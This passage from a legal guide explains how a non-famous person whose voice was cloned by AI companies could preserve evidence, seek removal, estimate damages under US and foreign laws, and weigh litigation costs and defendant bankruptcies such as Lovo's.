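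|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Publicity right and personal right, both judge-made | Customer appeal for the publicity right; no for the personal right | Usually for the publicity right; no for the personal right | No general exception; news, commentary and creative uses may be lawful |
| Germany | General right of personality | No, though a licence fee depends on market value | No, but it weighs against the user | Public availability is not consent; satire and art can be lawful |
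| China | Civil Code | No, but people must recognise the voice | No | Exceptions for some uses, such as necessary news reporting |
| India | Judge-made personality rights | Generally yes | Generally yes | Commentary allowed |
| South Korea | Unfair competition law; personality rights | Yes for unfair competition; no for personality rights | Yes for unfair competition | Consent to record for training does not cover selling a clone |
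| EU | GDPR | No | No, but purely personal use is exempt | Still personal data; exemptions for journalism and art |
| Denmark (bill) | Copyright Act amendment | No | Not in the rule as 정 describes it | The publisher must prove consent |
| United Kingdom | Passing off; data protection | Goodwill for passing off; no for data protection | Passing off requires a misrepresentation in trade | A photographer's licence did not protect Topshop |

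Company A would therefore gain little by moving to Germany or China, where the planner's lack of fame would not defeat her claim. It would have a better defence to a publicity claim in Japan or a passing off claim in Britain, because its customers do not know whose voice they are buying.

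## Work out what a claim is worth and how to bring it

The planner could have a good claim against Company A and still lose money by suing, because an unknown person's voice has a low market price and California's statute makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. She should estimate what she could recover before she spends much, and collect evidence while it is still online.

### Save the evidence before complaining

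Company A can take a voice off its website in minutes, so the planner should save the evidence before she writes to the company. She should download the demonstration clips as original files and keep a copy of the sales page with its address, price and date. If she generates speech with the product, she should record the exact text she typed, the settings and the version. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can later help show that nobody altered the file. Someone other than her lawyer should collect the evidence, because that person may have to testify about it.

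She should save every attempt, including the failures. Claimants often keep only the most striking outputs, and a court can't tell from those alone how typical they are. She should also read the terms before opening an account, because they may require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, and the company could argue that she accepted them.

Evidence from listeners is easy to spoil. A colleague who writes "Is this you?" before hearing of any dispute is a better witness than one who answers a leading question. The planner should keep such messages and ask each sender how they came across the voice. If she sends the clip to everyone she knows, nobody familiar with her voice will be left for a blind test.

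### Trace the recording and check the deadline

Next, she should list every online recording of her, noting who filmed it, who posted it and what she signed. An odd pronunciation that occurs in only one talk may help identify the source recording. Usually, though, the proof is in the company's files, and a claimant may wait a long time to see them. David Greene sued Google in January 2026, and Coats reported the ruling on Google's demurrer only at the end of October.

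A letter sometimes produces an answer sooner. Lovo told the voice actors' lawyers which recordings it had used before anyone had sued.

The planner has two years to sue in California and would have one in New York. Archived copies of the sales page may show when the company first offered the voice. Negotiations don't normally extend the deadline, so she should ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends it during talks. If the company refuses, she has to file before the deadline.

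### Ask for removal

Her letter to Company A should identify the voice, say that she never consented and ask the company to stop selling it. It should also ask for sales figures and tell the company to preserve its records. The reference clip and the download logs may be her best evidence, so she should not demand that the company delete everything immediately. The company can disable the voice and keep a sealed copy until the dispute ends.

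Removal requests to websites often fail because the claimant uses the wrong procedure. Takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act are for copyright owners, and the planner owns neither video. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement in such a notice can owe damages. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove only intimate images, within 48 hours. For an ordinary voice clone, she has to rely on the site's own rules. YouTube, for example, accepts privacy complaints about realistic AI content that sounds like the person complaining, but it considers whether the video is parody.

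The NO FAKES Act is still a bill, but its notice requirements are a useful template. Under the U.S. Senate text, a notice must include a signature, contact details, the name of the person imitated and enough information to find the material. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies.

Removing an imitation can also end a lawsuit without a ruling on whether the imitation was lawful. Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo court only for deletion, and he lost because the account had closed. A claimant who wants that ruling should ask for money as well.

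### What each law pays

Under all the laws in this table, a court can also order the defendant to stop. The last row covers a proposed law, and its sums come from the amended bill.

| Law | Fixed sum | Other money | Legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | $750, or actual damages if higher | Profits; punitive damages | The loser pays the winner's |
| California common law | None | Actual damages; punitive damages | Each side pays its own |
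| New York, section 51 | None | Actual damages; punitive damages for knowing use | Each side pays its own |
| Tennessee | None | Actual damages and profits | Each side pays its own, with an exception for members of the armed forces |
| Illinois Right of Publicity Act | $1,000, or actual damages plus profits if higher | Punitive damages for wilful use | The court may make the loser pay |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for intentional or reckless violations, or actual damages if higher | None | A winning claimant can recover them |
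| NO FAKES Act (bill) | $5,000 from an individual or $25,000 from a company for each work, or actual damages plus profits if higher | Punitive damages for wilful use | A losing defendant pays; a losing claimant pays only if she sued in bad faith |

A person can recover California's $750 minimum only once per claim, however many copies a company makes. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put a former employee's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his consent. He asked for $750 for each, more than $10 million in all. A California appeals court held that he had one claim and could recover the minimum once. Under a 2024 amendment to Illinois's biometric law, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's voiceprint by the same method likewise owes that person only one payment.

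In California, the heirs of a dead celebrity can claim at least $10,000 for an unauthorised digital replica in a film or sound recording, a much higher minimum than a living planner can claim.

A court order may matter more than money to someone who mainly wants the clone removed. Since January 2026, section 3344 has expressly provided for such orders, and a defendant normally has two business days to comply.

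### What Midler and Waits won

After the appeals court revived Bette Midler's case, a jury awarded her $400,000 in 1989. Young & Rubicam had to pay it because the judge had dismissed Ford from the case. Midler received no punitive damages.

Tom Waits won far more. On his voice claim the jury awarded $375,000 in compensation:

- $100,000 for the market value of his services
- $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings
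- $75,000 for harm to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value

The jury also awarded Waits $2 million in punitive damages and $100,000 for false endorsement. The appeals court cancelled the $100,000 because it compensated him a second time for the same loss, but upheld the rest. He kept $2.375 million, plus his legal fees.

Only $100,000 of that total was for the value of Waits's singing. Most of it was punitive damages against an agency and its client, which had gone ahead with the ad after a lawyer warned them Waits might sue. The total is a poor guide for a claimant without similar evidence.

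### Estimating a lost licence fee

A lost licence fee is what the defendant would have paid for permission. In *Midler*, Judge John Noonan measured the value of her voice by what the market would have paid her to sing the commercial herself. An expert starts with the claimant's own contracts, then looks at fees paid to comparable people. The expert then adjusts those figures for how long the use lasted, how widely the defendant sold the product and whether the licence would have been exclusive.

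The planner has no such contracts. Company A could have hired one of many unknown narrators for much less than $50,000, which limits the fee she could have asked for. Anonymous Fiverr buyers paid two professional actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, $1,200 and $400 respectively. The actors say the buyers were working for Lovo. Those payments covered limited uses, though, so a licence to sell a clone should cost more.

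If she would never have agreed at any price, that supports compensation for distress better than it supports a higher fee. Waits also refused to do commercials, and the jury valued his services separately from the harm to his feelings.

Juries can award large sums to people who aren't famous, but appeals courts may overturn the awards. Russell Christoff, a teacher and former model, found his face on jars of Nestlé's Taster's Choice coffee. His contract had promised $2,000 if the company used the picture on a label. A jury awarded him $330,000 in damages and about $15.3 million of Nestlé's profits. A California appeals court overturned the judgment, and in *Christoff v. Nestlé USA* (2009) the state's Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on whether he had sued in time.

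### The planner and a professional broadcaster

Suppose that section 3344 covers the clone and that Company A earned $600,000 in two years from a library of voices. Its records show that customers used the planner's voice for 2% of the speech they generated, and its costs were 60% of revenue. The profit from her voice is then:

$600,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = $4,800

Under the statute, she has to prove only the revenue that came from using her voice, which is $12,000, and the company has to prove its expenses. She can't simply point to the whole $600,000, because in *Olive v. General Nutrition Centers* (2018), a California appeals court required a model to show a causal link between the use of his picture and the revenue he claimed.

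Suppose the company had instead cloned a professional broadcaster and made the same sales. She already licenses a synthetic version of her voice for $20,000 a year, while the planner can support a fee of only $1,500. The broadcaster can also prove that a client cancelled a $25,000 contract because the clone was cheaper.

| | Planner | Broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee for two years | $1,500 | $40,000 |
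| Lost work | $0 | $25,000 |
| Company A's profit from the voice | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Total | $6,300 | $69,800 |

If the planner could not prove any fee, she would receive the $750 minimum plus the profit, for a total of $5,550. Company A would also argue that the awards count some money twice, because a licence fee would have been one of its costs. If the court agreed, the totals would fall to $4,800 and $65,000.

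The company could also argue that no sensible buyer would pay $40,000 for a voice that brings in $12,000. The broadcaster could answer that her existing contract shows the market price, and that a company can't lower that price by selling her voice badly.

Neither total includes distress, which counts as actual damage under section 3344. A jury that disliked the company might award the planner more for distress than for everything else, but she can't rely on that.

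### Legal costs

Suppose that each side would spend $150,000 on a trial and that the loser pays for both. If the planner wins, she keeps her $6,300. If she loses, she owes $300,000. Suing breaks even when her chance of winning, p, satisfies:

p × $6,300 = (1 − p) × $300,000

The answer is about 98%, or about 81% for the broadcaster. Real cases are usually worse, because judges often award winners less than they spent.

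A person who sues and loses may have to pay the other side's legal fees. Kierin Kirby, the singer of Deee-Lite, sued the games company Sega over a dancing video-game character that she said imitated her. She lost in *Kirby v. Sega of America* (2006), and the court ordered her to pay $608,000 for Sega's lawyers.

The planner could reduce the risk by relying only on the common law, under which each side normally pays its own lawyers. She would give up the minimum award and the chance to recover her fees, and she would have to persuade a court that the common law protects people who are not famous. She could avoid bills from her own lawyer by hiring one who works for a share of the award, but a third of $6,300 is $2,100, and few lawyers would take the case for that alone.

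Small claims court better suits a claim of her size. An individual in California can claim up to $12,500 there, the filing fee is under $100, and neither side brings a lawyer to the hearing. But a claimant who loses cannot appeal, the court has little power to order a company to stop selling something, and she may be unable to serve a company based in another state.

Joining other claimants also spreads the cost, but each may receive little. Facebook settled *Fraley*, the case about users' names and pictures in advertisements, for $20 million in 2013. People who filed valid claims received $15 each, compared with a statutory minimum of $750.

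Under the NO FAKES Act, Company A would owe at least $25,000 for a product designed to clone the planner's voice, about four times her estimated award. The money would go to the injured person, although CMS describes these sums as fines. If the planner sued in good faith, she would not risk having to pay the company's legal fees. The bill would also let her get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader, without first filing a lawsuit.

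### When the defendant cannot pay

Lehrman and Sage won an important ruling against Lovo in July 2025, but they may never collect anything. The Decoder's *Voice actors sue AI company over alleged unauthorized voice clones* reported that they were seeking more than $5 million. The two sides had until May 5, 2026 to finish gathering facts, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

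On May 27 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) says the filing automatically halts both lawsuits against the company and efforts to collect judgments already won against it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) quotes Judge J. Paul Oetken's order staying the actors' case and adjourning every deadline. The order cancelled a June 16 hearing on Lovo's request to dismiss the copyright claim over training.

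Lovo listed $245,224 of assets and $17,788 of liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities don't include the actors' claim at anything near $5 million. If the actors won that amount and received all the listed assets, they would collect less than five cents on the dollar, before the trustee's costs.

The actors suing Lovo might get nothing. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should expect little or no payment. That label is usually provisional, and a trustee who finds something to sell can invite creditors to file claims. No further step in the actors' lawsuit had been reported by early December 2026.

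Larger companies fail too. Character.AI, whose users made chatbots of real people, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell its business. It had more than $50 million of debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At that price, even if every creditor ranked equally, each would receive at most 40 cents per dollar owed.

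The planner should therefore ask early whether Company A can pay such claims or has liability insurance that covers them. The automatic stay normally protects only the bankrupt company, so she could still sue a founder who personally arranged the cloning. She should also write to the trustee, who might otherwise sell the model of her voice with the rest of the software.

### Whether the planner should sue

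A letter to Company A is worth sending because it costs little and may end the sales. If the company refuses, the planner could seek the money in small claims court. A full lawsuit makes sense only if the evidence shows much larger sales or deliberate misconduct that might justify punitive damages, or if other claimants are willing to share the cost.

The claim against Company B may be worth more. Its whole product is advice under her name, so she can link most of its revenue to her identity. She may also be able to prove that paying clients left her for the chatbot. If the company took in $100,000 and kept 40% as profit, she could claim up to $40,000, plus any fees she lost.

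Suing the satirist could be an expensive mistake. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, a defendant can ask a judge to strike out a claim that targets speech on a public issue. The claim survives only if the planner shows early on that she will probably win. If the judge strikes it out, she must pay the satirist's legal fees, even though nobody earned anything from the video.
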